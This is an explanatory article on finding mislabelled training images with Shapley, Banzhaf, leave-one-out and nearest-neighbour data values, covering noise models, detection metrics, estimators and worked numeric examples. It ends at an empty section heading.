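# Finding mislabelled training images with Shapley and Banzhaf data values

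## The task: finding randomly corrupted labels, and how a detector is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Developers train it on thousands or millions of images, each tagged with a class name (the label), by adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Some of the labels are usually wrong, because an annotator misread a blurry photograph or a script copied a misleading caption from a web page. Checking every image again is expensive, so anyone cleaning the labels needs a way to choose which images to check first.

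Data valuation gives every training example a number, its data value, for how much the example contributes to the trained model's performance. An example with a wrong label should contribute little or hurt performance, so the images with the lowest values are suspected first. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, both borrowed from game theory, average an example's effect over many smaller training sets.

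"Performance" here usually means accuracy on a validation set, which is a set of labelled images that the model never trains on. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of eleven data valuation methods, used 1,000 training examples and 100 validation examples per dataset. One of its datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes. Instead of pixels, the classifier received an embedding of each image, a vector of 2,048 numbers produced by a network already trained on a large photo collection. With 100 validation images, accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point, which is coarse for valuing a single example among a thousand.

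### Random label noise

The simplest model of a wrong label ignores the image altogether. An experimenter starts from labels that are (mostly) right, picks a fixed share of the training images at random, and replaces each picked label with a different class. This is random label noise, and the share of wrong labels is the noise rate, written η. With C classes, a true label y and a training label ỹ:

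P(ỹ = y) = 1 − η

P(ỹ = j) = η / (C − 1), for each class j other than y

In a set of 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, with η = 0.2, about 200 labels end up wrong. A dog image keeps its label with probability 0.8 and gets each of the other nine labels with probability about 0.022. Of the roughly 100 images then labelled "dog", about 80 show dogs and about 20 show the other nine classes, roughly two from each. Dogs still far outnumber every other class in this group, so a classifier can learn what a dog looks like despite the noise.

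Some papers use the same name for a slightly different recipe, in which the replacement label comes from all C classes and may therefore be the original one. If the experimenter picks a share p of the images, the real error rate is only η = p(C − 1)/C, as Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) derive in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. A nominal rate of 20% is then a real rate of 18% for ten classes and 10% for two. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) follows this recipe with nominal rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, which on ten classes means 22.5%, 45% and 67.5%. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) follows it too, but uses η for the nominal rate, so a label stays correct with probability 1 − η + η/C. *CS-Shapley* (2022) shuffles the labels of a random 20% of the training data, which has a similar effect because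 an image can receive a label from its own class. Two papers that both report "20% noise" may therefore test detectors on noticeably different tasks.

At a nominal rate of 100%, the two recipes give very different classifiers. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network both ways on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance level, when labels were drawn from all ten classes. It was 0.5% when they were drawn only from the nine wrong classes. Labels that are never right still carry information about the true class, and the network had learned it. Labels carry no information at η = (C − 1)/C, or 90% for ten classes, because every class is then equally likely whatever the image shows.

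Experimenters inject noise so that they have a list of labels known to be wrong. They compute the data values without this list and use it only to score the result. Jiang and colleagues did this with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the training labels altered. The list is incomplete, though, because some of the original labels are also wrong, and a detector that catches one of these is scored as raising a false alarm. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that 0.54% of the test labels in CIFAR-10 and 5.85% in CIFAR-100 are wrong. If the training labels are about as bad, the original errors hardly matter on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 with 5% injected noise, they would be about as numerous as the injected ones.

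Real annotation errors also cluster on classes that look alike. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, and the workers confused "truck" and "automobile" about 25–30% of the time, far more often than other classes. In *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) compared detection scores on these human errors and on synthetic errors in CIFAR-10 and got different results, so success on random noise is weak evidence of success on human errors.

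### Why a network can fit wrong labels

Large networks learn even labels that make no sense. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained several architectures on randomly assigned labels and found, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues recount, that deep networks fit them easily and have enough capacity to memorise the whole training set.

To study what such a network has learned, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class and trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels, varying only the starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their accuracy stayed near chance, and they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another. There was no rule to find, and each network had stored the labels in its own way. Storing labels takes longer than learning a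 real pattern. Attri and Guth estimate that, for a very large training set, a network needs about 35 passes through the data to get 95% of random labels right, compared with about 10 for true labels.

When only some labels are wrong, networks tend to learn the consistent majority early in training and the wrong labels later, a pattern that Baygorrea and Gomes trace through several earlier studies. At first, the mislabelled images stand out because the model's predictions still differ from their labels. Once the model has memorised them, its training loss on them (the penalty for misfitting the given label) can be nearly as small as on clean images, so how well a loss-based detector works depends on when the loss is measured.

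Memorising wrong labels lowers test accuracy. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, an eight-layer network with the standard loss function reached 93.5% test accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 labels, 69.7% at η = 0.4 and 32.6% at η = 0.8. Data valuation relies on this drop, because wrong labels would not receive low values if they did not lower accuracy on held-out images.

### From a ranking to a score

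A detector produces a ranking, which is a list of all n training images with the most suspect first. For data values this means the lowest value first. To get a list of suspects, someone has to cut the ranking at some point and flag the first m images. Suppose that k = ηn labels are really wrong and that h of those are among the flagged images. Then:

precision = h / m, the share of flagged images that are mislabelled

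recall = h / k, the share of mislabelled images that the list contains

F1 = 2h / (m + k), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a high F1 needs both.

Suppose two of ten images are mislabelled and a detector ranks them first and fourth. Flagging the top two images catches one error, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Flagging the top four in the same ranking catches both errors, so precision is still 0.5, but recall rises to 1 and F1 to 0.67.

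If a share η of the labels are wrong and a detector flags a random share q of the images, then on average a share η of the flagged images will be mislabelled, and they will include a share q of all errors. Precision is therefore η, recall is q, and expected F1 is 2qη/(q + η). Flagging 10% of the images under 10% noise gives 0.10, and flagging half of them under 20% noise gives 0.29. The best achievable F1 also depends on the cut-off, because a list longer or shorter than the number of errors cannot be perfect.

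| Noise rate | Share flagged | F1 by chance | F1 of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The rows for 100% are a little embarrassing for F1. Flagging the entire dataset, which helps nobody, beats every other way of guessing.

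Published papers use different cut-offs. Jiang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split the data values into a high group and a low group, then flagged the low group. This rule flags roughly half the data when the values are random, and on one of their tabular datasets with 20% noise the random baseline scored 0.29, as the formula predicts. Kwon and Zou, in *Beta Shapley* (2021), also formed two clusters but flagged only the examples whose value lay below the centre of the lower one. For evenly spread random numbers that is about a quarter of the data, which lowers chance F1 at 20% noise to 0.22. An F1 of 0.30 at that noise rate would be well above chance under the stricter rule but barely above it under the looser one. Two F1 scores are comparable only if they share the noise rate and the cut-off, or if each is reported with its own chance level.

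AUROC does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one, and it is 0.5 for a random ranking at any noise rate. The ten-image example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one mislabelled and one clean image. The mislabelled image in first place outranks all eight clean images and the one in fourth place outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

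A detector can have a high AUROC and still produce a ranking that is little help to a reviewer. Suppose 1% of 50,000 images are mislabelled, and a detector ranks all 500 errors directly behind the most suspicious-looking 5% of the clean images. Its AUROC is 0.95, but a reviewer who starts at the top will check 2,475 correct labels before reaching a wrong one. Kuan and Mueller argue that for large datasets, precision near the top of the list matters more than recall, since an analyst would struggle to review even 1% of several million images. They report "lift at 100", which is the precision among the 100 most suspect images divided by the noise rate η. A random ranking has an expected lift of 1, and the maximum is 1/η.

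Because of that ceiling, lifts from datasets with different noise rates are not directly comparable. Kuan and Mueller scored each image by the probability that a held-out model, one that had not trained on that image, assigned to its given label. On two versions of the human-labelled CIFAR-10 data, this score's lift at 100 was 11.10 and 2.49. The first lift is more than four times the second, but the noise rates were about 9% and 40%, so the ceilings were about 11 and 2.5. In both cases, essentially all of the top 100 images were mislabelled.

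A detector's whole ranking can be judged by plotting recall, the share of all errors found so far, against the share of images a reviewer has checked, starting with the most suspect. Random inspection gives a straight diagonal, with 30% of the errors found after 30% of the images. A perfect ranking rises in a straight line to 100% recall, which it reaches after a share η of the images, where η is the fraction of labels that are corrupted. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, drew these curves for three datasets, each with its own model. Inspecting by Shapley value found the errors soonest in all three. Ranking by leave-one-out value, the drop in performance when one example is removed from the full training set, worked reasonably well with logistic regression but was close to the diagonal for the other two models.

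Even without a complete list of errors, a reviewer can get part of the curve by checking a few short stretches of the ranking by hand. For example, *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (2020) reports the number of mislabelled images among the 100 lowest-valued, the 100 highest-valued and 100 randomly chosen images in a large chest X-ray collection. The count rose much faster among the lowest-valued images than in the other two groups.

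## Scoring images by retraining: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

The data values in this section all measure how much validation accuracy changes when you add one image to a training set and retrain the model. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only in which sets of other images they add the image to and how much weight they give each set.

### Utility and marginal contribution

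Let N be the full training set, with n images. For any subset S of N, the utility U(S) is the validation accuracy of a model trained only on the images in S. The empty set needs a utility as well, and *Beta Shapley* uses the accuracy of the best constant predictor, a model that returns the same class for every image. The marginal contribution of image i to a subset S that does not contain it is

U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

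and it is negative when the model gets worse after the image joins.

The leave-one-out value uses a single subset, which is everything except the image itself:

LOO(i) = U(N) − U(N \ {i})

The Shapley and Banzhaf values use all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets that leave image i out. Write M(i, s) for the average marginal contribution of i to the subsets of exactly s images. Then:

Shapley(i) = [M(i, 0) + M(i, 1) + … + M(i, n − 1)] / n

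Banzhaf(i) = [sum of U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) over all subsets S without i] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. These weightings differ greatly for large n, because middle-sized subsets vastly outnumber small and large ones. With 1,000 images, about 95% of the subsets of the other 999 contain between 469 and 530 images, so an image's Banzhaf value is close to the average effect of adding it to a random half of the dataset. The Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on subsets of fewer than 100 images.

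Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For image scoring, the players are the training images and the winnings are the model's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the idea to training data in *Data Shapley*, which gave the method its name. The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. Lionel Penrose described it in 1946, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later, according to *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), which applied it to training data.

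A data value depends on the learning algorithm and the validation images as well as on the training images, because the utility does. Ghorbani and Zou computed data values for face photographs from a dataset in which only 21% of the people are women, and scored a gender classifier on photographs balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man. These negative values more likely reflect the surplus of men in the training set than wrong labels.

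### A three-image example

Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart and has three training images. A and B carry correct labels and C carries a wrong one. Eight subsets exist, counting the empty one:

| Training images | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With no training images the model guesses and is right half the time. Either clean image lifts it to 0.7. C alone pulls it down to 0.4, which is worse than guessing. There are four subsets that C can join:

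| Images already there | Utility before | Utility with C | Marginal contribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The leave-one-out value of C uses only the last row, so it is 0. The Shapley value of C is about −0.067, the mean of the averages at size zero (−0.1), size one (−0.1) and size two (0). The Banzhaf value of C is the plain mean of the four rows, −0.075. A and B each have a leave-one-out value of 0.2, a Shapley value of about 0.183 and a Banzhaf value of 0.175.

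In the full set, A and B outvote C, so removing the wrong label doesn't improve accuracy. In a smaller set, C has fewer correct labels against it and lowers accuracy by ten points. The Shapley and Banzhaf values reflect this loss.

Leave-one-out does still rank C last here, but only because the model needs both A and B. Add a fourth image D, which is so close a copy of A that the model does equally well with A, with D or with both. The utilities of all sixteen subsets follow from the table above, and the values become:

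| | A | B | C (wrong label) | D (copy of A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.092 | 0.175 | −0.058 | 0.092 |
| Banzhaf | 0.088 | 0.163 | −0.063 | 0.088 |

Leave-one-out no longer distinguishes the wrong label from the two clean images, A and D. Removing either A or D doesn't reduce performance, because the other copy remains. Shapley and Banzhaf values still separate the clean images from the wrong label, because many subsets contain only one of the two copies. A training set of thousands of images contains many near-copies, so leave-one-out tends to give many clean images a value close to zero, similar to the values of wrongly labelled images.

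### Four axioms, one of which does not matter here

The Shapley value is usually justified as the only data value that satisfies four axioms. Linearity means that if the utility is a sum of two scores, an image's value is the sum of its values under each score. Validation accuracy is an average over validation images, so a training image's value is the average of its values for each validation image. The null-player axiom gives zero to an image that never changes the utility. Symmetry gives equal values to two images that always contribute equally. Efficiency requires the values of all images to add up to U(N) − U(∅), the utility of the full set minus that of the empty set. In the three-image example, the Shapley values add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

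Efficiency matters to someone dividing money among the people who supplied the data, but a reviewer looking for wrong labels only needs the order of the values. Kwon and Zou, and also Wang and Jia, point out that doubling every Shapley value breaks the efficiency axiom without changing the ranking. The Banzhaf values in the three-image example add up to 0.275 instead of 0.3, but this doesn't affect which image to check first.

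Without efficiency, the other three axioms allow a whole family of values, the semivalues. In the form that Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) give in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, a semivalue is any weighted average over subset sizes:

Semivalue(i) = p(0) · M(i, 0) + p(1) · M(i, 1) + … + p(n − 1) · M(i, n − 1)

The weights p(s) must be non-negative and sum to one. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on s = n − 1. Shapley sets every p(s) to 1/n. Banzhaf sets p(s) to the share of subsets that have size s.

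Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values both satisfy linearity, null player and symmetry, yet in the four-image table neither row is a rescaled copy of the Shapley row. Ghorbani and Zou were therefore wrong in 2019 to conclude that versions of these three conditions alone force the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, and that leave-one-out fails them. The Shapley value is unique only if efficiency is included, and ranking images doesn't require it. The axioms give no reason to prefer Shapley to another semivalue for finding wrong labels, so the choice has to depend on how well each one detects them and how much computation it takes.

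### Estimating Shapley values

Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require the utility of every subset of the training images. There are 8 subsets for three images, about a million for twenty, and a 302-digit number for a thousand, so every practical method estimates the values by sampling.

Most Shapley estimators use an equivalent definition, in which the training images are added to the training set one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of an image is its average marginal contribution to the images that come before it, over all possible orders. In the three-image example there are six orders. C contributes −0.1 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and 0 in the two where it comes last. The average is −0.4/6, or −0.067 again.

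Ghorbani and Zou's main estimator, truncated Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Train on the full set and record U(N). Resample the validation set many times to see how much the accuracy varies by chance, and use this to set a tolerance.
2. Draw a random order of the n images.
3. Go through the order from the start. After each image, retrain on everything so far and credit the change in accuracy to the image that has just joined.
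4. Once the accuracy is within the tolerance of U(N), stop training and credit zero to all the images left in this order.
5. Draw a new order and repeat, keeping a running average for each image, until the averages settle.

Without step 4, one order requires n trainings. Truncation avoids most of these, since each extra image changes the accuracy less as the training set grows. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to compute exact Shapley values, Ghorbani and Zou found a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 between the estimates and the true values. But when they cut every order after its first 25%, the resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the one from complete orders.

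For the number of orders, *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for one image:

T ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here T is the number of orders, r is the range of the image's marginal contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If marginal contributions lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so that r = 0.2, an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 738 orders. For a large dataset, an error of 0.01 is too large to be useful. If training on 1,000 images raises accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, the efficiency axiom fixes the average Shapley value at 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008. Reducing the error to 0.0005 takes about 295,000 orders by the same formula, and each order may need up to 1,000 trainings. The formula overestimates the number of orders needed, because it allows for contributions spread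 across the whole range when most are near zero. The amount of training required still explains why published experiments value only a few hundred or a few thousand images.

The one-pass gradient version, which Ghorbani and Zou call G-Shapley, avoids the retraining. It applies to models that learn by gradient descent, which means by many small corrections to their parameters:

1. Draw a random order and start from a model with random parameters.
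2. Update the model once, using only the first image, and measure the validation accuracy. Credit the change to that image.
3. Continue through the order, with one update and one accuracy measurement per image.
4. Repeat with new orders and average.

Each order now takes a single pass through the data, plus n accuracy measurements. The model never finishes training, so Ghorbani and Zou searched for the learning rate (the size of each update) that worked best for a single pass, and ended up with larger rates than in ordinary training. How closely the one-pass scores agree with truncated Monte Carlo depends on the model. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.80 to 0.88 for a small neural network. On the two image datasets with flipped labels, described below, it was only 0.57 and 0.62, but the one-pass scores still found the wrong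 labels about as quickly as truncated Monte Carlo did. A reviewer works from the bottom of the ranking, so disagreements among the clean images higher up do little harm.

### Estimating Banzhaf values by reusing every training run

The obvious way to estimate an image's Banzhaf value is to choose a random subset of the other images, including each with probability one half, then train once on the subset and once on the subset plus the image, and repeat with new subsets. Each pair of trainings gives information about only that image, so the whole procedure must be run separately for every image.

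Wang and Jia found a way to use each training run for all the images at once, which they call maximum sample reuse:

1. Flip a fair coin for every image in the training set to form a random subset.
2. Train one model on the subset and record its validation accuracy.
3. Repeat for as many subsets as the budget allows.
4. For each image, take the average accuracy over the subsets that contain it and subtract the average accuracy over the subsets that do not.

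The three-image example can be checked by hand, using all eight subsets as the sample. The four subsets with C have utilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.6. The four without C have 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.675. C's Banzhaf value is the difference, −0.075, and the same eight utilities give the values of A and B. The Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of a least-squares linear regression, fitted over all subsets, that predicts accuracy from the presence or absence of each image.

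To keep the error on every image within ε, with failure probability δ, the simple method needs on the order of (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) trainings. Sample reuse needs on the order of (1/ε²) · log(n/δ), so the number of trainings grows only logarithmically with the dataset size n. Wang and Jia compared both estimators with exact Banzhaf values on a ten-example synthetic dataset and found that the error of the reuse estimator shrank much faster.

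This works because each image joins a subset independently, by coin flip. The other images are therefore the same on average whether or not C is present, and any difference in average accuracy can only come from C. Sampling for a Shapley value makes every subset size equally likely. An image is more often present in large subsets than in small ones, so the subsets with C would also contain more of the other images, and the difference in accuracy would include the effect of that extra data. Wang and Jia prove that no choice of sampling distribution fixes this for the Shapley value. Reweighting the subsets fixes it in theory, but the weights involve very large binomial coefficients, which make the calculation numerically unstable when n is large.

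For a training set of 1,000 images, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Trainings | Values that this updates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, exact | 1,001 in total | all 1,000 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | up to 1,000 per random order | all 1,000 |
| One-pass gradient version | 1 single-pass training per random order, with 1,000 accuracy measurements | all 1,000 |
| Simple Banzhaf sampling | 2 per random subset | 1 |
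| Banzhaf with sample reuse | 1 per random subset | all 1,000 |

Wang and Jia allowed 100,000 samples per dataset in their detection experiments, which covered 2,000 images each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). If one sample is one training, this allows 50 random orders, so each Shapley value is an average of 50 marginal contributions. With the same number of trainings, each Banzhaf value is based on about 50,000 models trained with the image and 50,000 trained without it. This comparison slightly overstates Banzhaf's advantage. Its subsets hold about 1,000 images, and adding or removing one image changes the accuracy of such a model very little, so the estimate has to be more precise to be useful. Wang and Jia also argue that the Banzhaf ranking is more stable when repeated training runs on the same images give different accuracies.

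Even with sample reuse, scoring a couple of thousand images takes tens of thousands of trainings. Shapley and Banzhaf values take far less computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no training step. For example, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) derives the contributions of all images from one shared random subset.

### Beta Shapley and the weight on small subsets

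The three-image example suggests that wrong labels are easiest to detect in small subsets. If so, weighting all subset sizes equally is unhelpful, because the Shapley value then puts much of its weight on large subsets, where a mislabelled image looks like any other. Beta Shapley shifts the weight towards either small or large subsets.

The family is easiest to understand through a probability t. Draw t at random, let every other image join the subset with probability t, and measure the marginal contribution of image i. The average result is a semivalue, and the distribution of t determines which one. If t is always 1, the subset is everything else, which gives leave-one-out. If t is always 1/2, the result is Banzhaf. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every subset size is equally likely and the result is Shapley. Beta(α, β)-Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, a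 standard family of bell, ramp and U shapes on the interval from 0 to 1. The two parameters set the average of t, which is β/(α + β). For a training set of 200 images:

| Value | Average of t | Average number of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.06 | 12 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.20 | 40 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 99.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 99.5 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.80 | 159 |
| Beta(1, 16) | 0.94 | 187 |
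| Leave-one-out | 1 | 199 |

Beta(16, 1) puts about 99% of its weight on subsets of fewer than 50 images, compared with 25% for Shapley. Banzhaf and Shapley have the same average subset size, but nearly all of Banzhaf's subsets contain between 86 and 113 images.

Kwon and Zou justified the shift with an experiment in 2021. They took 200 training examples, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and used logistic regression to compute the average marginal contribution of clean and mislabelled examples separately for each subset size. The two groups differed clearly in small subsets. The gap closed as the subsets grew, and above about 150 examples the 95% confidence bands overlapped on all the datasets shown. They also flipped 10% of the validation labels, which makes the test harder. With two classes, a model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of about 0.1 + 0.8a, so every difference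 in accuracy shrinks by a fifth.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason. As a subset grows, the effect of one more example shrinks while the statistical noise in its average marginal contribution rises, so the effect becomes harder to detect. The theorem covers only subsets much smaller than the square root of the number of examples, which is about 14 for 200 examples, so only the experiment supports the claim about subsets of 150.

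In the detection test, with 10% of labels flipped, Beta(16, 1) had an average F1 of 0.458 over fifteen datasets, compared with 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.14 under Kwon and Zou's rule for flagging examples. The extra weight on small subsets helped less on image embeddings. Beta(16, 1) scored 0.547 against 0.523 for Data Shapley on Fashion-MNIST and 0.482 against 0.477 on MNIST, and both methods scored 0.272 on CIFAR-10. Using only subsets of a single example gave a lower average than Beta(16, 1), at 0.442. Kwon and Zou attribute this to training that fails on so little data.

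Another problem with small subsets is that their utility is partly arbitrary. Nobody would train a ten-class image classifier on three images, so there is no standard for how it should behave. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that the code of the OpenDataVal benchmark ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the model or dataset. They tested how much such choices matter on five medical, social and similar datasets by treating every subset below a cut-off size as untrained and varying the cut-off from zero to 10% of the data. The typical example's Shapley ranking shifted noticeably, but Banzhaf rankings stayed nearly the same because almost none of the Banzhaf weight falls on such small subsets. Leave-one-out does not use small subsets at all.

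Banzhaf lost this advantage when Diehl and Wilson changed the performance score instead of the cut-off, for example by giving false alarms a different cost. Across the changes they tried, between 2% and 5% of the examples moved into or out of the lowest-valued 10%, which is a sizeable part of the list for a reviewer with time to check a tenth of the dataset. Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, propose a measure of how far a ranking will shift when the utility changes, and find that the size of the shift depends on the choice of semivalue. Anyone who uses Beta(16, 1) or another value that favours small subsets should therefore decide how the model behaves on a handful of images before computing any values, and report the decision.

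### The 2019 label-flip experiment

Ghorbani and Zou's inspection curves, which showed that using Shapley values uncovered the errors soonest, came from the three set-ups below. In each, they changed some of the labels and computed the values with truncated Monte Carlo, measuring accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 examples.

| Data | Training examples | Wrong labels | Model | Leave-one-out against random inspection |
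|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 3,000 | 600 | naive Bayes, which works from word counts | about the same |
| Flower photographs, five classes | 1,000 | 100 | logistic regression on embeddings from the Inception-V3 network | clearly better |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and tops against shirts | 1,000 | 100 | network with one convolutional and two fully connected layers | about the same |

The near-failure of leave-one-out on spam and Fashion-MNIST fits the four-image example. With 1,000 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and deleting one of 3,000 emails barely changes a model built on word counts. Most leave-one-out values are therefore likely to be zero or one step away from it, so the ranking mixes clean and wrong labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the small network's accuracy also varies between training runs, and this variation can easily exceed the effect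 of one image.

The flower result is the most relevant to image collections today, because logistic regression on embeddings is fast enough to retrain thousands of times. Data Shapley's advantage over leave-one-out was also smallest there. The data, the model and (for spam) the noise rate all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made leave-one-out fail. Data Shapley was compared only with leave-one-out and random inspection, not with the simpler method of checking which labels the model fits badly.

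Later work has narrowed the claims for Data Shapley but has not overturned the claim that it can find mislabelled images. Tian and colleagues review studies from 2024 and 2025 in which training on the highest-valued images was sometimes no better than training on a random selection. One cause is redundancy. Near-copies of a good image all get similar, high values, so a selection by value can fill up with duplicates or with images from a single class. The same studies found that Data Shapley works well for selection when the dataset contains low-quality or noisy examples. Finding wrong labels is easier than choosing a good training set because harmful images only have to score below useful ones, and the values do not have to predict how well a selection of images works together.

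## Shapley and Banzhaf values from nearest neighbours

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Scalability vs. Utility* that truncated Monte Carlo and the one-pass gradient version could handle about 1,000 examples when the model was logistic regression or a shallow network. With more data or a deep network, neither method finished in a reasonable time.

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier stores the training images and classifies a new image from the labels of the K stored images closest to it. Adding a training image only adds one entry to the store, so there is nothing to retrain. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring closeness, so each image usually goes through a pretrained network first and the classifier compares the resulting embeddings.

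Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, proved that sorting the training images once per validation image is enough to compute exact Shapley values for this classifier. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) lists the resulting score, KNN-Shapley, among the most practical data valuation methods.

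### The exact recursion

Take one validation image and rank the n training images by their distance from it, nearest first. Let m(i) be 1 if the training image at rank i has the same label as the validation image, and 0 if it has another label. The KNN utility of a subset S is

U(S) = (sum of m over the K images in S nearest to the validation image) / K

If S holds fewer than K images, the sum covers all of them and the divisor is still K. For larger subsets, U(S) is the share of the K nearest images with the right label, so it can take values between 0 and 1 even for a single validation image. Writing v(i) for the Shapley value of the image at rank i, and assuming n is at least K:

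v(n) = m(n) / n

v(i) = v(i + 1) + [(m(i) − m(i + 1)) / K] · [min(K, i) / i]

The calculation starts with the furthest image and works inwards. Its correctness follows from comparing the utility of a subset after adding image i with its utility after adding image i + 1 instead. If the subset already holds K images closer than these two, neither enters the K nearest and the utility stays the same. Otherwise either one would enter and push out the same image, if any, so the two utilities differ by (m(i) − m(i + 1))/K.

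The difference between the two Shapley values is therefore this amount times the probability that fewer than K closer images are already present. In a random order, image i is equally likely to take any position among itself and the i − 1 closer images, so this probability is K/i, or 1 when i is smaller than K. The furthest image enters the K nearest only if it is one of the first K images in the order, which has probability K/n. It then adds m(n)/K, so its average contribution is m(n)/n.

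Suppose K = 2 and the validation image has the label "dog". There are five training images, and the second nearest is a dog with the wrong label "cat":

| Rank | Label | Actual class | m | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cat | cat | 0 | 0/5 | 0 |
| 4 | dog | dog | 1 | 0 + (1 − 0)/2 · 2/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | dog | dog | 1 | 0.25 + (1 − 1)/2 · 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | cat | dog | 0 | 0.25 + (0 − 1)/2 · 2/2 | −0.25 |
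| 1 | dog | dog | 1 | −0.25 + (1 − 0)/2 · 1/1 | 0.25 |

One of the two nearest images has the label "dog", so the full set has utility 0.5. The empty set has utility 0, so the values add up to 0.5, as the efficiency axiom requires. The mislabelled image has the lowest value.

A single validation image is not enough to identify a wrong label, though, because a real cat in second place would also have received −0.25. The final data value separates the two cases because it averages over all validation images. A real cat lies close to many validation cats, which give it positive values. A dog labelled "cat" lies close to validation dogs, which give it negative values, and far from the validation cats. Beyond the K nearest, an image at rank i receives at most 1/i, so the distant cats add too little to offset the negative values. This assumes the validation labels are right.

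The leave-one-out value for this classifier is (m(i) − m(K + 1))/K for the K nearest images and 0 for all others. It looks better than the Shapley value in the example, where the mislabelled image gets −0.5 and the rest get 0, but it leaves most images tied in a large training set. With K = 5 and 100 validation images, at most 500 training images can have a nonzero value, so in a training set of 50,000 at least 49,500 are tied at 0, whether their labels are right or wrong.

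Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, corrected the utility of small subsets. If S contains one image and K = 5, the utility above is at most 0.2, although a classifier with one stored image would give that image's label a probability of 1. For subsets smaller than K, their version divides by the number of images present, and it gives the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. With two classes, the values in the example become 0.2, −0.425, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.175 from nearest to furthest. The mislabelled image still has the lowest value, but the fifth-nearest image, a real cat, now has a negative value too.

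The correction affects only subsets with fewer than K images. These carry K/n of the Shapley weight, or 0.5% for K = 5 and n = 1,000 images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original and corrected versions had identical F1 scores.

### The cost of sorting

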